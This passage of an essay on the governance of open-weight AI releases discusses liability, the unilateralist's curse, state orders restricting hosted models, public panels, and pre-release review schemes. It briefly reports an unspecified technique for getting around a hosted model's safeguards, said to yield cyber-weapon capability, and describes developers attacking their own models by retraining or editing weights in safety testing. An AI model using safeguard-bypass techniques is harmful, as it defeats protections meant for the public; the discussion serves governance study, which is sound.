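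Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 13 days before an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. During those days, anyone with the hardware could run a model that came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own attack tests, while ENISA may still have been waiting for access to Mythos.

Some Europeans called the June order a "wake-up call". It gave supporters of open models a good argument about sovereignty, because no foreign company or government can switch off a model that a country already runs on its own machines. But that country would still depend on a foreign developer for the next version. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) raises the issue of institutional capacity as well as access. An agency that receives a powerful model also needs people who can use it and the authority to get flaws repaired.

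A country can also reduce its dependence by dealing with several companies. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models when it received Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But both companies are American, so using both protects the agency from one company's decisions more than from the US government's.

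This does not mean Anthropic should have published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Publication would have given the model to ENISA at once, but also to every criminal with enough hardware, before the partners had found those 10,000 flaws. Much of the unfairness came from how Anthropic chose which organisations got early access. It could have reserved more places for public agencies and small defenders outside the United States. Even then, it could not have guaranteed their access, because the US government could overrule it.

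### People whose work trained the model

Illustrators, writers and programmers whose work was used to train a model have a complaint whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Atkinson argues that openness does not excuse copyright infringement, breaches of privacy or broken contracts. Publishing the weights makes a breach of privacy much harder to undo.

An open release may treat these people better in another respect. A company with a closed model can charge them for something their own work helped to build, while an open model is free to use. But free access does little for an illustrator whose clients now use the model instead of hiring her. She gets the same free copy as everyone else, including people who contributed nothing, so it is hard to call that a fair share of the benefits.

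### Careful developers and careless ones

Suppose two companies finish similar models in the same week. One spends three months reviewing its model, and the other releases its model immediately. By the time the review ends, many businesses may have built products around the rival's model and have little reason to switch. Being first also brings users and recognition that help a company keep its lead. Atkinson complains about this kind of pressure, saying that open developers measure themselves against companies with incentives to cut corners.

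This is plausible, but there is little evidence of how much a careful developer loses. The unfairness comes mainly from letting each developer decide how much care to take, since the most careful company then bears the loss from a precaution that benefits everyone. A common rule would remove much of that disadvantage. Seger would apply the strictest requirements only to the most advanced models, whose developers can afford them, which would leave smaller companies freer to catch up.

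### Who pays when a free model causes harm

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares the assumption that developers should not have to pay for harm done by free models to charitable immunity, an old legal doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. Choi calls the theory discredited. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives away a model has to take reasonable care, just as a charity that gives away soup has to keep its kitchen clean.

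Atkinson reaches a similar conclusion and would hold open and closed models to the same standards, except for a narrow legal protection for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Atkinson used to be a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, so this criticism does not come from a commercial rival.

There are good objections to treating open and closed developers identically. An open developer earns nothing from most downloads and cannot see how people use the model. If someone uses it to commit a crime, a different person may have removed the safeguards. Large companies can also afford lawyers and insurance more easily than universities, so heavy liability could leave open release to the richest developers and increase the concentration of power that openness should reduce.

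A duty of reasonable care avoids some of these objections because it does not make a developer pay for every crime someone commits with its model. For example, Stability AI might have to explain why it did not filter the training data of its early image models, but it would not automatically owe money to every victim.

This leaves some victims with nothing. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and a criminal still uses its model to hurt someone, the victim may have no one to sue except a criminal who has disappeared. Under Endörfer's argument, the victim would still be owed compensation, because the harm was foreseeable even if the developer was not negligent. A common fund could pay it. The United States has one for people injured by vaccines, financed by a tax on vaccine sales. Free models have no sales to tax, so the money would have to come from somewhere else, such as a charge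 on large developers or on companies that earn money by hosting open models. Such a fund would work better for lost income or the cost of restoring a hospital's computers than for sexual images, because money cannot undo the harm they cause.

### Could a release wrong the model itself?

A more speculative complaint is that publishing the weights could wrong the model, if it has interests. *Model welfare and open source*, an online essay, compares a release to publishing a scan of a human brain, which strangers could copy, alter and torture endlessly. The essay argues that a conscious model would prefer to avoid this, and that a developer who keeps the weights could still decide later to treat the model better. One reader replied that a company can also alter or delete a closed model, whereas people who care about an open model might keep it running. The essay also asked three models about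 being released, but the prompts put them under some pressure to answer, and the same reader suspected that models would rationalise any situation they were persuaded they were in. Their replies are therefore poor evidence of what they want, or of whether they want anything. Without better evidence that models have interests, this complaint carries much less weight than those of people whom a release could harm.

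## Who has the right to decide on an open release?

Releasing or withholding a powerful model can be unfair to someone, so it matters who has the right to decide. At present, the developer nearly always decides. Researchers as a group, governments and the people a release affects also have some claim to a say.

### The developer

The developer built the model and usually knows it best. In most fields, people can publish their work without asking anyone, and publishing weights is also a way to share research. A government with the power to forbid releases could use that power to hide embarrassing findings or favour friendly companies. American cryptographers had similar worries when the NSA asked to see their papers.

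The First Amendment protects free speech in the United States, but it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Researchers publish and study weights as they do papers, but a computer can also run them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections whether or not weights count as speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

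Freedom of expression is a good reason to distrust censors, but a weaker reason to leave the decision entirely to the developer, because the usual liberal argument lets people make their own choices only as long as they don't harm others. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) accepts that argument for most decisions about using AI, but not for those that significantly affect third parties. Even a developer who cares only about the public good may misjudge those effects.

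### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories have each built a similar model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory studies the question honestly and independently, but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes the model. A single release is enough to cause the harm, because everyone can then download the model.

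When any laboratory can release an AI model on its own, the most optimistic one in effect decides for all the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *N* agents can each act alone, and each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

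The calculation assumes that every laboratory wants what is best for everyone, that the effect is the same whoever publishes, that the laboratories make their mistakes independently, and that their estimates are not biased towards release. Real companies may profit from publishing, which probably makes them too optimistic and worsens the problem. On the other hand, their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be 10 per cent rather than 65.

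Bostrom and colleagues propose that each agent defer to the group enough to cancel the bias towards action. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", so a laboratory that lost a vote would keep its model's weights private but could still argue that the model was safe. The table shows how much a binding majority vote would help if each laboratory had an independent 10 per cent chance of error.

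| Number of laboratories | Chance of a harmful release if any one can publish | Chance if a majority must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |

Laboratories that cannot hold a vote, perhaps because they don't know who else has a similar model, can still require stronger evidence before they release their own. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where actions are as likely to be good as bad and each agent's estimate of an action's value is quite noisy. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero. If two agents can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 times the typical error, and if four can, for one at least as large as the typical error. A laboratory should therefore be more cautious if many others could publish the same thing and have chosen not to.

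Errors compound in the same way when every reviewer has a veto. If a beneficial release needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can stop a resolution. A wrong veto does less lasting damage than a wrong release, since the reviewers can change their minds later, but people lose the benefits in the meantime. Requiring a majority protects against both mistakes.

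Another objection is that people who acted alone have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that society already punishes dissent heavily and that another rule favouring conformity would slow progress further.

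These examples are less of a problem for the theory than they seem. As one reader of the essay pointed out, the curse depends on people sharing a goal and disagreeing about how to reach it. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's goal, so she had no reason to defer to them. For the same reason, the curse applies to only some disagreements about open models. Ten laboratories that disagree about whether a model could help someone make a virus can learn from one another's estimates. But if they disagree about how much privacy or free expression is worth, the most permissive one has not necessarily made a mistake.

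In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong thinks that institutions usually keep the curse under control. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such protection is missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says that future AI could combine all three. A hosted release resembles sending the drug to the next trial because the developer can still stop it, whereas no one can stop an open release once it has happened.

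Armstrong also thought that small companies need to worry less than large ones, because governments can more easily regulate their products after the fact. That reasoning does not hold for open weights, because neither small nor large companies can recall them.

### Researchers as a group

If one laboratory should not decide alone, the research community is the obvious body for it to defer to. Researchers understand the evidence, can respond faster than a legislature, and have made such decisions before. Bostrom and colleagues cite two examples, neither of which began as a law: the geneticists' halt of 1974 and a later agreement among scientific journals to screen papers for information that people might misuse.

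It is less clear who would vote. Bostrom and colleagues start with everyone able to take the action, because that group is fairly easy to identify. For open models, this group would mainly be companies with a product to sell. It would also exclude anyone who had decided years earlier that such models were too dangerous to build, which would tilt the result towards release. Widening the vote to all competent researchers would reduce that bias. A company that intends to release its model regardless of the result could reasonably lose its vote, since it would influence the others without giving up its own freedom to release.

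Researchers may share interests even when they work for different employers. Armstrong recalls that when critics challenged the experiments that made flu viruses more transmissible, the scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities close to their own. These methods work well for ordinary research but were not designed for research that carries a small chance of causing a pandemic.

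Researchers' expertise also covers only part of the decision. They can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they have no special authority to say how much risk other people should accept for the sake of openness. Critics raised this objection to the Asilomar conference, which excluded the public. A group of researchers could still contribute a lot without claiming that authority, for example by publishing a joint estimate of a model's risks before its developer decides whether to release it.

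### The state

A government can claim to act for everyone in its territory and can quickly force a developer to comply. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

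The two sides gave different accounts of why this happened. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said the technique that had apparently alarmed officials, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

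David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described a much more serious problem. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the technique could produce a working cyber weapon. He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a review by the Department of Commerce (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). The order had lasted less than three weeks.

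Secrecy made the order hard to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons or legal basis. It was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. Without published reasons, people could suspect a grudge but not check whether there was one. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June.

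The legal basis was doubtful as well. The Department of Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it had used this power to block sales of advanced chips to China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Someone who gets an answer from a hosted model may also not have received an export at all, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. The government could argue that users can train a copy on the model's answers, but under its own rules, merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

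The order also harmed people who had no part in the dispute. Legion, an American company that makes tools for lawyers, employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It sued the government in an American court on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). *Who decides who gets to use a piece of software?* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a researcher in Berlin and a software team in Bangalore who lost access to the models because of one government's decision. They could not vote for that government, and challenging it would have been much harder for them than for Legion.

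A state may still be justified in stopping some releases. If Sacks was right about the danger, waiting for a new law might have been reckless, and governments sometimes have good reasons to keep details of a security flaw secret. But the government could have kept the technique secret while publishing the order, its legal basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic itself said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had a commercial interest in saying so then, but Rozenshtein, a law professor with no such stake, also called for Congress to set standards and a procedure.

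Secrecy has remained a problem. In early August, the government reportedly finished a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. Developers and the public cannot judge whether officials are following the rules without seeing them.

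### What a state could do about published weights

The order worked because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted models. Anthropic could switch them off in hours and switch them on again when the government reversed its decision. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have stopped the company from serving the models, but people who had already downloaded them could have kept using them.

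A state therefore has most of its power before publication. American export law may also suit that stage better, because weights are, in Rozenshtein's view, the clearest example of a technology it could cover. After publication, the law itself becomes an obstacle to state control. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, partly to protect free access to information.

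The Progressive, an American magazine, provides a precedent. In 1979 its staff worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from public sources and planned to print an article about it. The US government obtained a court order to stop them, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information and the order could no longer keep it secret.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A government could, for instance, tell hosting platforms to remove a model or forbid cloud companies to run it. Such orders would inconvenience law-abiding businesses most and would not reach copies people had already stored.

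The US government also has no direct authority over a Chinese developer such as Z.ai. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the unilateralist's curse applies to governments instead, and the most permissive country decides for the rest. Ten governments that each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a release are in the same position as the ten laboratories. Strict national rules can still delay a release if most leading developers are subject to them, but only an agreement between governments would remove the problem.

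### The people affected

Companies that publish weights often say they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings of this: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing the decisions about it. Publishing a model helps with use and development, but it does not share the decision to publish, which the company has already made for everybody.

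Emad Mostaque defended Stable Diffusion by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Yet his company, Stability AI, was itself unelected when it decided to release the image model to the world.

Supporters of openness can fairly reply that users of an open model gain real power over it, which is more than most public consultations offer. But this power goes to people who want to use the model, and being able to download it does nothing for those who would rather it did not exist.

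The public might also vote to restrict access to AI, as democratic governments already restrict some medicines. Seger and colleagues discuss an AI tool for discovering drugs that could also design poisons. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would need the tool, so access could be limited to a small number of laboratories and everyone could still have the medicines. If the public chose this arrangement, people would share control over AI by deciding together to limit access to it.

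Nobody could hold a public vote on every model. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when it meets three conditions:

- The decision imposes costs or benefits on people other than the one deciding.
- Those people cannot easily opt out of the effects.
- The effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process.

The release of a capable open model usually meets the first two conditions. A hospital, for example, cannot opt out of the risk from attackers who have GLM-5.3. Most models fail the third condition. A small translation model, for instance, is unlikely to affect outsiders enough to justify months of hearings.

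Ovadya and colleagues also describe six levels of public control, which they call Democracy Levels. Applied to open releases, they would look like this:

| Level | The public's part in the decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the developer decides alone |
| 1 | A public panel gives advice when the developer asks for it |
| 2 | The panel's decision takes effect unless the developer vetoes or amends it under rules set beforehand |
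| 3 | The panel's decision binds the developer |
| 4 | A binding panel meets automatically, for example whenever a model passes a set level of capability |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such panels meet |

AI companies have tried public input, mostly at level 1. In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a chatbot. It adapted the results to train a research model, and later used one of the principles in a model it sold. Meta has held Community Forums, where members of the public discuss AI, but these only inform its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board has more power because it can make binding rulings about individual posts on Meta's platforms, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

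These exercises show that members of the public can produce advice a company finds usable. They are weak evidence about open releases because they dealt with how a product should behave, not whether a company should release it. A company can more easily accept advice about a chatbot's behavior than a refusal that could make it lose its lead over competitors. The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research are a better precedent in one respect, because the city council acted on their advice even though scientists cared a great deal about the outcome.

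Critics worry that public panels would slow AI development and weaken democratic countries against their rivals. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow, but they offer this more as a hope for better methods than an established fact. The Cambridge board took far longer than Z.ai waited before publishing GLM-5.3. A panel would probably be more useful for setting general rules in advance, such as how much added pandemic risk is acceptable, than for judging each model as it appears.

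### People in other countries

A published model is immediately available across borders, but elections and courts mostly operate within a single country. Seger and colleagues suggest choosing a panel by lot to reflect the make-up of a whole region's population, or even the world's. The members would hear from experts and interested groups before deciding. Volunteers would have a weaker claim to speak for everyone, because people who volunteer tend to have more time and stronger opinions.

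A panel of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Today, a few American and Chinese companies make most decisions about open release. Meta has run deliberations in many countries, so the problems of language and travel can be solved. Governments that restrict public debate might be a bigger obstacle, since their citizens might not feel free to say what they think.

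A random panel can also leave out the people a model is most likely to harm. Most of its members may never have worried about sexual deepfakes, and a majority could decide that cheap image tools are worth the harm to a minority. The panel should hear directly from the groups most at risk. Some protections, such as a ban on releasing models trained on images of child abuse, should not depend on a vote.

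A global panel would also lack the legal power to enforce its decision. A developer could promise to obey the panel, as Kevin Esvelt promised to obey the islanders of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, but a rival that had made no promise could still release its model. Until governments agree to give such a panel authority, it would mainly make it harder for a developer to claim that the world wanted a release.

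### Standards of legitimacy

People who will never agree about a model can still agree on a fair way to decide, much as a losing party accepts an election. They might reasonably expect the decision-maker to give reasons, be independent of those who stand to gain, hear the people affected, allow an appeal and have legal authority. The June order and OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 both fell short of these standards.

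| Standard | The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's release of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The government published none | OpenAI published a study of the risks |
| Independence | The government was already in dispute with Anthropic | OpenAI judged its own model |
| A hearing | Officials dealt privately with the company, not its users | Outside experts commented on the tests, but the public had no say |
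| Appeal | Customers could sue after losing access | No appeal could undo the release |
| Authority in law | Uncertain | The ordinary freedom to publish |

Reasons are the easiest to provide. A developer or an official can explain what the tests found, which risks seemed acceptable and why, even if some people remain unconvinced. Some details may have to stay secret, but an independent reviewer could read them and check whether they support the decision.

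Independence is harder to achieve, because most people who understand advanced models work for companies that build them or want to. Governments have interests too, since they want their own industries to win and their intelligence agencies may prefer that certain flaws stay unfixed. No reviewer is free of all these ties, but a body whose members disclose their interests and do not depend on one company or minister would clearly improve on both cases in the table.

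A hearing is easier to arrange than an agreement because it can end on a set date whether or not people agree. But it must take place while what people say can still change the decision.

If a regulator wrongly blocks a model, a court can order it to allow the release, but nobody can take back weights that have been published. People who object to an approval therefore need time to appeal before publication, so an approved model might have to wait, perhaps for two weeks, before its weights come out. Developers also need protection from delay. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the US Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, and to go to court and prove their case there if they wanted to ban a film. Similar limits would stop a regulator from blocking a model by never reaching a decision.

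Legal authority does not require moral agreement, since parliaments pass laws over the objections of a minority. But a minister's order alone does not establish that authority. When the US government announced its voluntary framework, Just Security noted that a compulsory permit system would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

Meeting all five standards takes time and money, which would be wasted on a weak model whose developer can reasonably decide alone. The standards matter when a release could do serious and irreversible harm to people who cannot avoid it. A developer's right to publish its own work does not include a right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept from such a model. A national authority could decide that for its own citizens, but it would also be deciding for foreigners who never elected it. It could reduce this problem by letting foreigners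 give evidence and by sharing its findings with their governments, but only a treaty could give those foreigners a formal share in the decision.

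## What would a review before release involve, and what do laws require?

AI researchers have tried several kinds of ethical review since 2020, and two recent proposals adapt the idea to open weights. Reviewers had the most influence when they saw a project early and controlled funding the researchers needed. Current laws mostly require less than these proposals. The European Union requires developers to assess the risks of their most capable models, open or closed. No federal law in the United States requires a review before an open release. China requires reviews of some research projects and public services, but these may not cover publishing weights.

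### Why ordinary ethics boards miss harm to society

An American university researcher who wants to experiment on people usually needs approval from an institutional review board. These boards protect research participants, following principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that under federal rules, the boards should disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they judge a study's risks.

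Suppose a university team trains a voice-cloning model on public recordings. Many research ethics boards would decline to review the project because it studies an algorithm rather than a person. If the team paid 20 volunteers to judge how realistic the copies sounded, a board would check that the volunteers had consented, but it would not ask what fraudsters might do with the model.

Some organisations have therefore set up their own ethics bodies. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists a Microsoft Research programme from 2013 and a Google DeepMind committee from 2019. In 2020, Stanford University introduced a review that covers harm to society as a whole.

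### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's main AI institute, known as HAI, pays for research in many departments. It releases a grant only after the researchers have completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, describe how it works:

1. The researchers write a statement, at least a page long, about the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They explain what they will do about those risks, and consider what might happen if a company they don't control copies the work.
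2. The institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund on scientific merit and sends them to a panel of professors from fields such as medicine, philosophy, sociology and computer science.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
4. The panel either clears a proposal or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. It can recommend against funding, but the institute has the final say.

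In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response to all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and it eventually supported all 41.

Some researchers made specific commitments. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and recognised that an oppressive employer could misuse them. After talking to the panel, it promised to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present, because the panel worried that schools might use the tutors to replace teachers.

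Another team, which worked on satellite images, argued that its project added little risk because authoritarian states could already build their own surveillance models. Developers of open models often make the same marginal-risk argument. The panellists noticed that the team had only assumed spies would prefer other data, but they cleared the proposal without asking the team to respond.

In 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned. The table shows how many of these proposals each issue came up in.

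| Issue | Raised by the researchers | Raised by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data or participants represent everyone | 18 | 6 |
| Involving the people affected | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Harm to particular groups was the panel's most common addition. This matters for open models because a developer can easily overlook people who bear most of the risk and get few of the benefits.

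Of the 35 researchers who led the small projects, 23 answered a survey. All 23 were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced their project's design. In interviews about 15 of the projects, four people could name a concrete change. These figures probably make the review look better than it was, since some researchers had applied for the grants because of it, and those who disliked it may not have answered. A medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped to decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms, which is also the hardest part of deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

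The approval of 41 out of 41 is hard to interpret. The conversations may have fixed the problems, or the professors may have been reluctant to stop their colleagues' work. The panel also had no members of the public, which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Even so, Stanford HAI was still using the review after five years, according to its *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024). Much of the review's influence came from its timing and its link to grant funding. One researcher could not act on the panel's comments because the project had already collected its data. A company that pays for its own training has no grant to lose, so its reviewers would need another source of power, such as a law.

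### Impact statements and ethics flags at conferences

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried a lighter approach in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's possible good and bad effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. In about 10 per cent of papers, the researchers effectively declined to discuss the effects, some writing only "Not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a model whose weights the company never published.

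*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines a sample of the statements, in which researchers discussed bias, privacy, labour and the environment, and recommended ways to reduce harm. So some researchers took the task seriously. But Ashurst and colleagues found that statements used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones, by 4.6 to 3.6 on average. Counting words is a crude measure, but researchers have a reason to present their own work favourably. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a similar problem with research funders, who stress public benefit in their criteria and give applicants little reason to mention harm.

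NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Its organisers could also reject papers on ethical grounds, and they rejected four in 2020, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

Rejection may not change the research, however. At ICLR, another leading conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026 and traced 446 that their authors had released or resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, and 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 76, or 17 per cent, had a relevant change to the research or to procedures such as consent, data access or release.

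Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection, when new reviewers might never learn of the problem. The 17 per cent figure probably understates the effect of the flags, because it leaves out authors who abandoned a project. Some flags may also have been mistaken, since usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the concern.

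A conference has even less influence over the release of open weights than over papers. It can reject a paper about a model, but the researchers can still put the model online.

### What researchers thought of review

In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or a similar conference. Of the 3,030 they contacted, 524 answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should practise review before publication, 20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat. The survey defined review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, so these answers don't show support for letting anyone block publication.

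The researchers also distinguished between ideas and working models. While 84 per cent thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Most of the others preferred to encourage sharing without requiring it. In 2019, then, most of the field did not think that researchers must always release a model's weights. Opinion may have shifted since, because open models have become far more useful and dangerous.

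The survey also bears on who should review models. Researchers placed the most trust in scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations. They rated their trust in the United Nations to shape AI in the public interest at 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public rated theirs at 1.06 in a similar survey. A reviewer that scientists accept may therefore still need to earn the public's trust.

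### Release in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and posted it in February 2026. Its central idea is that a developer should open a model only as far as the evidence shows to be safe. The tiers have no numbers, but they run roughly as follows:

- Anyone can download the weights. This would remain the rule for most models.
- Only researchers with checked credentials can download them, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. This tier is for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value.
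- Researchers can experiment with the model in a controlled environment, known as a sandbox, but never receive the weights.
- Nobody outside gets the model, because no form of release is safe enough.

Reviewers would test a model for specific threats, such as whether it could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. One suggested method is a safety case, in which the developer makes a precise claim about safety and supports it with evidence and an argument. Government AI safety institutes would write the thresholds and testing methods with help from biologists, chemists and other specialists. The institutes might also work with intelligence agencies, which could supply classified information about threats.

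Exceeding a threshold would therefore block an unrestricted release, but someone still has to set the thresholds. The proposal also doesn't name anyone who must approve a release. Unless a government appoints someone, the developer would judge its own safety case.

Letting approved researchers download the weights is the least secure option, because one careless or dishonest recipient can make them public. Meta restricted LLaMA this way, and the weights leaked after about a week. A sandbox is more secure because the weights never leave the host, but it is a form of hosted access and has most of the same drawbacks for users.

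### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues give much more detail about testing in their November 2026 framework, which covers only open models close to the frontier. Their review starts before training, when the developer decides which dangerous material to leave out of the data. The developer also estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. This gap tends to grow with model size, so developers have reason to think about release before choosing the size.

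Once the model exists, the developer attacks it as a criminal might, by retraining it, editing its weights or merging it with other models. Ordinary tests only question the model, so they may miss abilities that a determined user could bring out. Outside auditors need full access to the weights to run these attacks themselves. The developer then compares the results with what people can already do using other tools, and repeats the relevant tests if it later changes the training or gives the model new abilities.

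The review a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simple evaluation. It is unclear whether a model such as GLM-5.3, which is only a few months behind the best closed models, needs standard tests or only a simple evaluation.

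The developer uses the results to place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | The developer publishes them with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | The developer stages the release, restricts it to approved users, or hosts the model while it evaluates a weight release |
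| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

The red lines come from a companion document and cover areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. Tse and colleagues would set the limits lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model cannot monitor users or cut them off. To decide whether a model is too dangerous, they weigh society's ability to cope against the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the places where people might use it. They recommend an overall judgement and give no formula.

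This makes the result depend on whose ability to cope the developer considers, which Tse and colleagues do not settle. A bank in Singapore with its own security team might withstand attacks that would shut down a small hospital in Malawi, and an open release reaches both countries on the same day. A developer might never publish a strong model if it had to protect the least prepared country, but considering only its own country would leave people in less prepared ones to bear the harm.

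The framework also leaves the decision to release with the developer. The yellow zone requires "authorization", but the framework does not specify from whom. It assumes that the company has its own risk committee and review board. Outside auditors may examine the model, but no outside body has to approve its release. The framework cites Z.ai's two-week review of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, although Z.ai helped to write the framework.

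### The ethical questions left out

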